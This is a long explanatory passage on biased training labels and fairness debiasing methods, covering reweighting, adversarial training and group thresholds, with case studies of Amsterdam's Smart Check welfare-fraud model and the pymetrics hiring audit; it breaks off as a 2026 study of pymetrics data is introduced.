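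Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians who behave identically. In each group they stop 100 people for something serious, and use force on 30 of them. They stop another 200 Black pedestrians for no good reason, and use force on 20 of them. The records show force in 30 per cent of the white stops and 17 per cent of the Black stops, so the officers appear harsher towards white people. Yet 20 Black pedestrians suffered force that white people behaving the same way did not. Adding the usual control variables may not help, since the records leave out much of what made the officers suspicious.

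Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York's stop records for 2003 to 2013. Using the conventional method, they estimated that officers had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. When they allowed for biased stops, the estimate rose to about 56,000. Their estimate of how much of all force used against Black and Hispanic people was discriminatory rose from 10 to 39 per cent of incidents.

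These estimates assume that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a Black or Hispanic person pass. They also assume a proportion of stops that were discriminatory, which the researchers took from a separate analysis. In a 2026 *Corrigendum* they reported that a coding error had set this proportion at 35 per cent for Black civilians instead of the intended 32 per cent. Correcting the error changed the numbers slightly but did not change the conclusions.

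*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) considers what researchers can still learn from data on people who have already been arrested. If prosecutors rely only on an incident report to decide whether to bring charges, researchers can ask how those decisions would change if each report described the person as Black or white at random. This question makes sense even if the arrests were biased, but the answer would not show whether they were.

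The stops themselves are better studied with a record that the police did not create. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used phone location data to measure the speeds of 222,838 Florida drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft, whether or not an officer stopped them. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, notes that the result may not hold for other drivers or other states. In this sample, a model that used citations as its label for speeding would have overstated how often minority drivers broke the limit.

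### Hiring data that looked fair

Employers' past decisions are another common label. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers rebalance such data without correcting the decisions. They used data from an audit study, an experiment in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that are comparable except for one characteristic. For this study, researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in the United States. Employers called back 19 per cent of the applicants aged about 30, and 14 per cent of those aged about 50 or 65. Since the applicants were equally qualified, the gap was evidence of age discrimination.

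Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers. They first deleted randomly chosen older applicants who had received no callback, until both age groups had the same callback rate. On the original test labels, one type of model, a random forest, had a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points lower for younger applicants, which suggested a slight preference for older ones.

They then repaired the test labels by estimating how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback. They used the estimates to move callbacks from some younger applicants to some older ones until both groups had the same callback rate. Measured against the repaired labels, the same random forest had a false positive rate 4.2 percentage points higher for younger applicants. For a neural network the gap was 9.5 points, the disparity of about 10 per cent that they emphasise. Training the random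 forest on repaired labels as well reduced its gap to 1.7 points.

The direction of the result is more convincing than its exact size. The models were weak. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who did not, they ranked the first higher less than 60 per cent of the time. The repaired labels are also estimates, since nobody knows which applicants lost a callback because of their age. As published, the procedure gives callbacks to the older applicants whose age seems to have mattered least. This is the opposite of its stated aim, though it may be a misprint.

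### What better data can correct

Choosing a better label helps when an organisation has recorded what it cares about but trained its model on something else. Tax audits are another example. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the US Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not know anyone's race. Part of the reason may be what the service tries to predict. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, a model built to detect overclaimed tax credits selected Black taxpayers at higher rates than others and found substantially less underreported tax in total. But a better label may also be flawed. A chronic condition appears in a patient's file only after a doctor diagnoses it, so counting conditions could still understate the needs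 of people who rarely see a doctor.

Audit studies can measure discrimination in human decisions without relying on the decision-makers' records. They cannot show who would have been good at the job, and they cover only the characteristics and stage of hiring tested. They are also harder to interpret when the decision-maker is an algorithm. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) trained a model on admissions scores for 1,112 applicants to a master's programme, then changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in the applications. The model scored the male versions about 0.6 points lower on a scale from 4 to 20. The researchers think missing information caused the gap, rather than biased scores, because models with fuller information showed almost no gap.

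To test a remedy, Isley and colleagues also deliberately biased the scores in favour of men. They had a language model rate each application on hundreds of criteria chosen by experts, such as coursework and the strength of references, and trained the admissions model only on those ratings. This model selected groups of students who were more diverse and better qualified than those chosen by a model trained on the full text. The study measured qualification by the original admissions officers' scores, so the method's success depends on those scores being sound.

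Random checks can supply missing outcomes. A bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, accepting some losses to learn who repays. For policing, Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras that record every passing car, or checkpoints that stop drivers at random. But a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data. Random checks also wouldn't have helped the hospital, which already knew what every patient cost. Even CNAF's random sample recorded a household that the fund had only underpaid as a case with nothing to find.

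## How do debiasing methods work, and what do tests of them show?

Collecting better labels takes time and money, and is sometimes impossible. Most debiasing methods accept the labels an organisation already has and try to improve a chosen fairness metric. Developers can change the training data, change how the model learns, or leave the model alone and change how its scores become decisions. Ferrara sets out the usual case for each. Changing the data works with any kind of model, but developers get few guarantees about how much accuracy they will lose. Changing how the model learns typically gives the best balance between accuracy and the metric, and changing how scores become decisions avoids the expense of retraining.

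### Before training: reweighting

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method that gives every person in the training data a weight, so that some count as more than one person and others as less:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The top line is the share of people who would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom line is the share who actually have it.

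In the two-group example, each group has half of the 2,000 people, and 700 people in total, or 35 per cent, have the outcome. If group and outcome were unrelated, 17.5 per cent of people (0.5 × 0.35) would be in group A and have the outcome. The actual share is 25 per cent, so each of these people gets a weight of 0.175 / 0.25 = 0.7.

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the outcome | 500 | 0.7 | 350 |
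| Group A, without it | 500 | 1.3 | 650 |
| Group B, with the outcome | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| Group B, without it | 800 | 0.8125 | 650 |

The weighted base rate is 35 per cent in both groups. The developer then trains an ordinary model on the weighted data. Group and outcome are no longer related in this data, so an input such as neighbourhood stops being useful if it predicted the outcome only by indicating a person's group. The developer needs to know people's groups during training, but the model can make predictions without them. The method is simple enough for public bodies to use, and Amsterdam applied it to a model for detecting welfare fraud.

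Reweighting trains a model as if the outcome were equally common in both groups. Kamiran and Calders had in mind cases where discrimination explains the difference, such as an employment bureau with records of companies favouring white men for senior posts. In such cases, the reweighted data may be closer to the truth than the original records. But if the outcome is a disease that really is more common in group A, reweighting misrepresents the population, and the model may underestimate the risk to group A.

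Equal base rates in the training data do not guarantee equal results either. Suppose the new model's only input is the original tool's flag. In the weighted data, about 78 per cent of flagged people and 11 per cent of unflagged people have the outcome, almost the same as before. With any threshold between those two figures, the new model flags the same people as the original tool, 500 in group A and 200 in group B. Kamiran and Calders claim only that predictions are likely to become less discriminatory.

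They also tried changing the labels. In a hiring dataset that favours men, this means relabelling the most promising rejected women as accepted and the least promising accepted men as rejected, until both groups have the same acceptance rate. In their experiments, training on the changed labels reduced the gap in the model's predictions with little loss of accuracy. However, a developer who uses this method needs to be confident that the original decisions were unfair.

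### During training: penalties and adversaries

A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its prediction errors. The simplest way to change this is to penalise it for treating groups differently:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ, which determines how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. Suppose one version of a model has an error rate of 10 per cent and a gap of 20 percentage points, and another has an error rate of 12 per cent and a gap of 5 points. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.12 and 0.125, so training favours the first version. If λ is 0.2, they are 0.14 and 0.13, so training favours the second.

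Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, use a second model, called an adversary, instead of a fixed penalty. The adversary learns to guess each person's group from the first model's prediction. Training rewards the first model for predicting the outcome well and for making the adversary guess badly. At each step, the first model's numbers change by:

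change = g − (the part of g that lies along h) − α × h

Here g is the change that would reduce prediction errors fastest, and h is the change that would help the adversary most. The middle term stops the first model from improving in ways that also help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary perform worse, and α controls how strongly.

The adversary's inputs determine which fairness metric the method targets. If the adversary receives only the prediction, the method aims for demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, the first model only has to remove information about a person's group beyond what that outcome provides, which leads to equal error rates.

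In an example in the paper, models were given an invented dataset and predicted an outcome from a person's group and a noisy measurement, u, that tended to be higher in one group. The ordinary model used 0.7u and added 0.7 for members of that group. The debiased model used 0.6u and subtracted 0.6 for members of that group, so they needed a measurement one unit higher than other people's to get the same prediction.

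Zhang and colleagues then predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, aiming for equal error rates between women and men.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The gaps almost disappeared, and accuracy fell only from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent. But debiasing barely helped the model identify high-earning women. It correctly identified 327 of the 590 in the test data, up from 325, while the number of high-earning men it correctly identified fell from 2,062 to 1,840. If a bank had relied on these predictions, two more high-earning women and 222 fewer high-earning men would have received loans.

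The method is also "hard to get right and often touchy", according to Zhang and colleagues, because the wrong settings quickly make training fail. Their own models tended to drift towards demographic parity until the researchers raised α gradually during training. They prove that the method achieves the chosen metric, but acknowledge that most real applications do not meet the proof's conditions.

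### After training: a threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. Lowering a group's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. An operator can equalise only the true positive rates by moving one group's threshold until the two rates match.

Equal error rates are harder to achieve, because a single threshold in each group has to match two numbers at once. Suppose a lender's score works badly for group Y, and the best threshold there approves 75 per cent of the people who would repay and 25 per cent of those who would default. The score works better for group X:

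| Threshold in group X | Approved, among those who would repay | Approved, among those who would default |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60% | 10% |
| 550 | 82% | 22% |
| 500 | 90% | 40% |

None of these thresholds matches group Y's rates. But the lender can approve everyone in group X who scores above 600, refuse everyone below 500, and toss a coin for everyone in between. This approves 75 per cent of those who would repay, halfway between 60 and 90, and 25 per cent of those who would default, halfway between 10 and 40. The error rates now match, but only because the lender ignores some of what it knows about group X. Two applicants from that group with a score of 550 may get different answers.

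Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under different lending rules. The most profitable rule sets a separate threshold for each racial group to maximise profit. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3 per cent of that profit, equal true positive rates 92.8 per cent, equal error rates 80.2 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent. Among applicants who would have repaid, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify under the single threshold than white or Asian applicants. Equal error rates removed that gap but made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers of every race to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only when an organisation can't get better inputs or more data.

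### The objection to separate cut-offs

With separate thresholds, two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex. The operator also has to know each person's group when deciding, which reweighting avoids.

Using separate cut-offs for different groups can be legally risky. Kamiran and Calders discuss the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. They also describe a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that stopped insurers from charging women less than men, although men had more accidents. A lender with separate cut-offs would have to explain how its policy differs from what the law forbids, even though neither example concerned debiasing. The 1991 US ban on ranking job applicants within their own ethnic group is closer, since such a ranking has much the same effect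 as a separate cut-off. But Wisconsin's supreme court approved separate risk tools for women and men because they were more accurate, so the legal risk probably depends on the field and the reason for treating groups differently.

The moral objection is strongest when the scores are calibrated, and weaker when the same score corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups, as COMPAS scores did for women and men. Hardt and colleagues defend their adjustment by saying it moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker, but in their own example some of that burden fell on borrowers who would have repaid.

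An objection in principle to separate cut-offs may also apply to some other methods. The adversarial model that required a higher measurement for one group had in effect applied different cut-offs to the groups, although nobody had written a rule to do this.

### Threshold adjustment in eight settings

Most studies of debiasing use the same few datasets. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, ran one threshold-adjustment tool from the free toolkit Fairlearn in eight evaluations: reoffending, income, bar exams, consumer loans, farm loans, health care, school results and a benchmark collection. Each evaluation used two or three types of model, for a total of 21 combinations. Narla measured the gap in selection rates between the most and least selected groups before and after adjusting for demographic parity.

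The adjustment narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where it had been above 20 percentage points. In one of the bar exam models, it fell from 35 points to 3. But the gap widened in 3 of the 4 combinations where it had been below 5 points. Narla concludes that an organisation should measure the gap before adjusting a model, because adjusting a nearly fair model can create the disparity the adjustment was meant to prevent.

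These counts are small, and the eight evaluations use only seven independent data sources because two share the same law school data. Counting those data once leaves 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12, depending on which version is kept. The five failures reversed under further checks. In four of them, the measured gap depended on very small groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 combinations improved. In the remaining failure, the model had fitted its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records worked poorly on new ones. With thresholds chosen on separate records, its gap fell from 24 points to less than 1, instead of rising to 36.

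The evidence of harm is weaker than it appears from the "3 of 4" count. The three gaps grew from 1.8 to 1.9 points, from 0.5 to 1.6 and from 0.9 to 3.1. The two larger increases were in farm lending, where the groups were types of business. One model there originally predicted default for only about 2 per cent of borrowers, which left little room for a gap. After debiasing, it predicted default for 16 to 19 per cent. Measured as a ratio, the disparity between partnerships and corporations shrank. Partnerships were 0.65 times as likely as corporations to be flagged before debiasing and 1.04 times as likely afterwards.

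The ratio between groups can also improve while results get worse for every group. One consumer-lending model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters at 2.8 times the rate of the richest quarter. The adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but predicted defaults rose from under 4 per cent to about 40 per cent in every income group, twice the actual default rate. Part of the increase came from a second change. The adjusted thresholds gave equal weight to accuracy among defaulters and non-defaulters, while the original model used a standard cut-off. A lender that refused everyone flagged would refuse rich and poor applicants at about the same rate, but would refuse far more people in both groups than before.

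### Who gains and who loses

Earlier studies of image and language models found that debiasing often narrowed gaps between groups by making results worse for all of them, which researchers call levelling down. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in models that make decisions from tabular data about people. They tested eight debiasing methods on 32 tasks, each involving one protected characteristic, and repeated every test on 20 random splits of the data.

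They found that the methods mostly transferred favourable decisions between groups. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64 per cent of cases and fell in 3 per cent. The advantaged group's fell in 52 per cent and rose in 7 per cent. These are the averages for the three most widely adopted methods, where selection means a favourable decision:

| | Selection rate, disadvantaged | Selection rate, advantaged | True positive rate, disadvantaged | True positive rate, advantaged |
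|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 34.8% | 48.9% | 60.5% | 70.4% |
| Reweighting | 38.5% | 44.6% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| Adversarial training | 35.4% | 46.2% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Adjusting predictions for equal error rates | 39.2% | 46.5% | 63.1% | 66.0% |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap in selection rates mainly by lowering the advantaged group's rate, and barely raised the disadvantaged group's. All three methods also increased the share of qualified people in the advantaged group who were denied a favourable decision.

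Chen and colleagues then applied the most advanced of the eight methods only to the disadvantaged groups. Those groups kept their gains, no other group's selection rate fell, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The total selection rate was only about 1 percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. A bank might be able to approve a few more loans, but an employer with a fixed number of vacancies cannot hire more people. Using a different procedure for each group is also open to the same objection as using separate cut-offs.

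Some organisations have little choice of method. Colleges often buy software that predicts which students may drop out, and the contract typically prevents them from inspecting or changing the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. They tested six adjustments that a college could make without access to the model. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The study covers one college and a simulated contract, but its title describes a real danger, that the figures for different groups on a college's dashboard converge while struggling students in some groups still get no help.

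### The cost in accuracy

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) compared 17 methods on eight tasks, and no method was best everywhere. Predictive performance fell in 42 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the measure. Fairness improved in 46 per cent of cases, and both fairness and performance got worse in 25 per cent.

The loss of accuracy varies a lot, even on the same data. In one of Narla's law school evaluations, three models reduced the gap in selection rates by 96 or 97 per cent. One lost 1 percentage point of accuracy, while the others lost about 15 and 16. As in the lending example, these losses include the effect of the second change to the thresholds.

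Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that debiasing barely affected accuracy in four programmes with limited places. Precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in each. One programme, in Johnson County, Kansas, used a model to choose 500 people for mental-health outreach who were at risk of going to jail. Among people who were later jailed, white people had been 40 to 100 per cent more likely than Black people to be on the list. The researchers lowered the threshold for groups the model was missing and raised it for others, keeping the list at 500. In tests on later data, this brought the rates for Black and white people close together.

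A simple calculation suggests why the loss can be so small. Suppose that, to equalise the rates, the operator of a list of 500 people replaces 40 who each have a 50 per cent risk with 40 who each have a 45 per cent risk. The list then reaches two fewer people who need help, and precision falls by 0.4 points. The loss is larger when the operator has to go further down the ranking to close the gap, or when the metric is stricter, as demographic parity was in the credit-score example.

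The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the labels. In the example of East and West, police recorded only 120 of West's 300 offenders. If a debiased tool flagged those 120 and another 60 whom the police had missed, the 60 would count as mistakes in a test against police records, and the tool would appear less accurate even though it had found more offenders.

### Trade-offs and unstable results

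The conflicts between metrics also appear in tests. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found that most methods fail to remove group information from a model's internal features. On income data, a method that did remove it cut the gap in selection rates from 40 points to 4 but widened the gap in error rates from 28 to 40. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reducing bias on one protected characteristic can increase it on another.

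The same method can also give different results by chance. Narla cites a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues, which found that fairness methods were sensitive to how researchers divided the data into training and test sets. Fairlearn's tool randomises some decisions, so Narla's own results changed between otherwise identical runs until Narla fixed the random numbers the tool used. Fixing them makes an experiment repeatable, but the decision about an applicant near the threshold still depends on which random numbers were used.

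Small groups make the problem worse. In Johnson County, the adjustment reliably narrowed the gap between Black and white people. Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11 per cent of the data, varied much more from one period to the next. A developer who checked only one period could have reported an unusually good or bad result for Hispanic people as the effect of debiasing.

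## What happened when Amsterdam debiased its welfare-fraud model?

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The first version was biased against migrants, so the city reweighted the training data, and the bias nearly disappeared in tests. About a year later, in 2023, staff used the new version on live applications and found it was biased in the opposite direction. The city abandoned the project.

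Much of what we know comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists. The city gave the journalists its code and documents and ran their tests on its own records.

### The plan

Amsterdam's caseworkers review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports a city adviser's figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped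 to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Officials had good reason to worry about bias. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-care benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved algorithmic risk profiles, and it resigned in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An earlier version used age, which the city dropped after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates.

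The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second employee investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

Amsterdam trained its model on data from 3,400 past investigations, so the data covered only people whom staff had chosen to investigate. France's CNAF, by contrast, trained its model on a random sample. More than half of the Amsterdam cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

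### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

On the first three measures, the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. On the last, it was harsher on Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. COMPAS showed the same pattern. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate, but flags on them were slightly more likely to be correct.

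The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation. With base rates that far apart, a model with the same precision and true positive rate for both groups would still have had a false positive rate about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, roughly the gap Smart Check had. But the base rates depend on what staff considered worth investigating, so they do not show that non-Dutch applicants made more errors.

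The city decided to equalise the second measure, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of their whole group. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the last measure because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. This broadly follows the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which advises developers to consider who might be harmed, and how, before they choose a metric.

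The city's reasoning is sensible, but equalising its metric would not give honest applicants in both groups the same chance of avoiding a flag. Only about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing worth investigating. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.7 per cent, matching the Dutch one, the false positive rate (the share of honest applicants who are flagged) would still have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants.

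### Reweighting the data

In 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

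Unusually, the city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers. They were biased too, but in the other direction, more often wrongly investigating women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city used the kind of reweighting that Kamiran and Calders describe. Among applicants labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other applicants. The city did not try to correct any other disparity.

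On the 2021–22 applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the public register of algorithms said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

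However, some other gaps remained or grew. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. Reweighting can change how the model uses every input, so it can affect groups that nobody meant it to affect.

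Overall accuracy may not reveal such shifts. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a population in which the base rate was 13.5 per cent for a minority group and 10 per cent for everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' false negative rates, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority group, whose false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points. Overall accuracy barely changed.

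A missed case in medicine, where Ionescu and colleagues work, is a patient who goes without care, but in Amsterdam it was a person who avoided an investigation. Reweighting there would therefore be more likely to harm the group with the lower recorded base rate, which was Dutch applicants.

### The 2023 pilot

The city tested the reweighted model on live applications between April and August 2023. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26 per cent), according to Çapkurt's (2025) article on legal protection against risk profiling, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*.

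Lighthouse found that most of the original disparities had reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, although the main aim had been to reduce them, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process.

The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports on its project page that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the city flagged more people and the flags were about as reliable as before, it must have wrongly flagged more people, though their share of all flags could have fallen slightly. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot,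 so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

### Why the results reversed

The threshold probably explains much of the increase in flags. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of about 1.27, but the model was trained on data in which roughly half the cases were worth investigating. If only 7 per cent of real applications were, and nothing else differed, the odds would be 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93), or about 0.1. The city would then have been flagging people whose applications had as little as a 9 per cent chance of being worth investigating. The true share is uncertain, since 7 per cent is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but Lighthouse also concluded that the threshold was too low. It is less clear why the mistakes now fell more heavily on women and Dutch applicants.

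Reweighting may have contributed to the reversal, but it cannot fully explain it. The same reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally on the 2021–22 applications. It was still biased against men on those applications, and the city had never reweighted by sex. Unless the reversal was partly chance, something else must have differed in the pilot, such as the applicants or how staff judged their applications.

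The mix of applicants could have changed in the year or more between the two tests. Applicants could refuse to let the model process their data, which might have skewed the pilot, but Çapkurt reports that none did.

Staff may also have judged flagged applications differently in the pilot than in the first test. A flag counted as a false positive if staff decided the application did not need investigating. In the first test, experts made that decision in a trial with no consequences. In the pilot, staff used a checklist that included whether the three data points that mattered most to the model gave a clear sign of a problem. A change in how staff made these decisions could alter the measured bias even if the model flagged the same people.

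The pilot's pattern also resembled the one the city had found among its caseworkers, who more often wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals. Perhaps staff found fewer problems with these groups' applications whether the model or a caseworker had selected them. That could be because the applications had fewer errors or because staff were more lenient, and the published totals do not show which.

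Chance could plausibly explain any single gap. Suppose half of the 408 flags were mistaken, and equal numbers of women and men applied. A 22 per cent gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 13 per cent of the time. Lighthouse examined eight characteristics, so one such gap would be unsurprising. Reversals on most of the eight are harder to attribute to chance, although the characteristics overlap, so the results are not independent.

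The city may also have fitted its correction too closely to one metric and one set of applications. If part of the original nationality gap was due to chance, the city would have overcorrected by removing all of it. This might help explain the reversal for Dutch applicants, but not the one for women.

The evidence therefore supports the view that the threshold contributed to the extra flags, and suggests that reweighting alone did not cause the reversal. It cannot distinguish a change in applicants from a change in staff judgement, or show how much was due to chance. The city could have learned more by having staff check a random sample of the pilot's applications, including unflagged ones, without seeing the scores.

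The records also limit what outsiders can establish. Because of data protection law, the city gave Lighthouse only totals for each group, which the journalists could not check. The city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from its published ones by more than rounding would explain, although they led to the same conclusions. Separate totals for women and for migrants do not show how the model treated migrant women, a problem that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about before the pilot.

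### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise the harmful kinds. This seems right, particularly since the caseworkers would not have met that standard either.

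When the city ended the pilot, it went back to a process its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uncomfortable with this and said returning to the old process was itself a decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Before stopping, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

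For many welfare recipients, a fairer model would not have been enough. In March 2022, over a year before the pilot, the Participation Council had called for the project to end. It argued that processing everyone's personal data this way was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory too. But she and other advocates wanted the city to address what they saw as the real problems, including the rising cost of living, the amount of paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants.

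Benefit recipients elsewhere have similar reservations about AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys that asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept a higher risk of wrongful rejection in return for faster decisions by AI. Recipients were less willing than non-recipients, who consistently overestimated recipients' trust in AI. Telling people that they could appeal to a human administrator increased trust only slightly.

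De Zwart also advised the city to stop. He argued that the city had not shown Smart Check was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment, and asked why it did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

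## What does passing a bias audit prove?

Amsterdam tested its reweighted model itself, and the model looked almost unbiased on old applications but failed on new ones. An employer that buys a screening tool usually relies on a bias audit, a check of whether the tool meets a stated fairness metric, often using the vendor's own data. The hiring vendor pymetrics passed such an audit in 2020. Six years later, a different team published a study of how pymetrics's models had handled about 4.2 million real applications.

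### The audit of pymetrics

pymetrics screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, the company typically has 50 to 100 of the employer's successful staff play the games, then trains the model to distinguish them from other players. It tests the model on a separate reference group of past players, usually more than 10,000, with racial and sex groups equally represented. If the model fails the four-fifths rule for any group, pymetrics searches for another combination of inputs. If it finds none that works, it does not deploy a model.

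Researchers at Northeastern University checked this process in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that the source code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors also tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated data about an employer's staff, but never succeeded. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

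pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. It paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings, and the contract let them publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, which states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The separate report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, omits its section on model training at the company's request.

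These safeguards seem reasonable, and the audit's narrow scope is a bigger limitation than its funding. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or to test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or how pymetrics monitored models already in use. They could not directly check whether the reference group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. They found that the company tested its models as it claimed to, on people it had selected.

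### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The company provided the data voluntarily and could not veto the findings.

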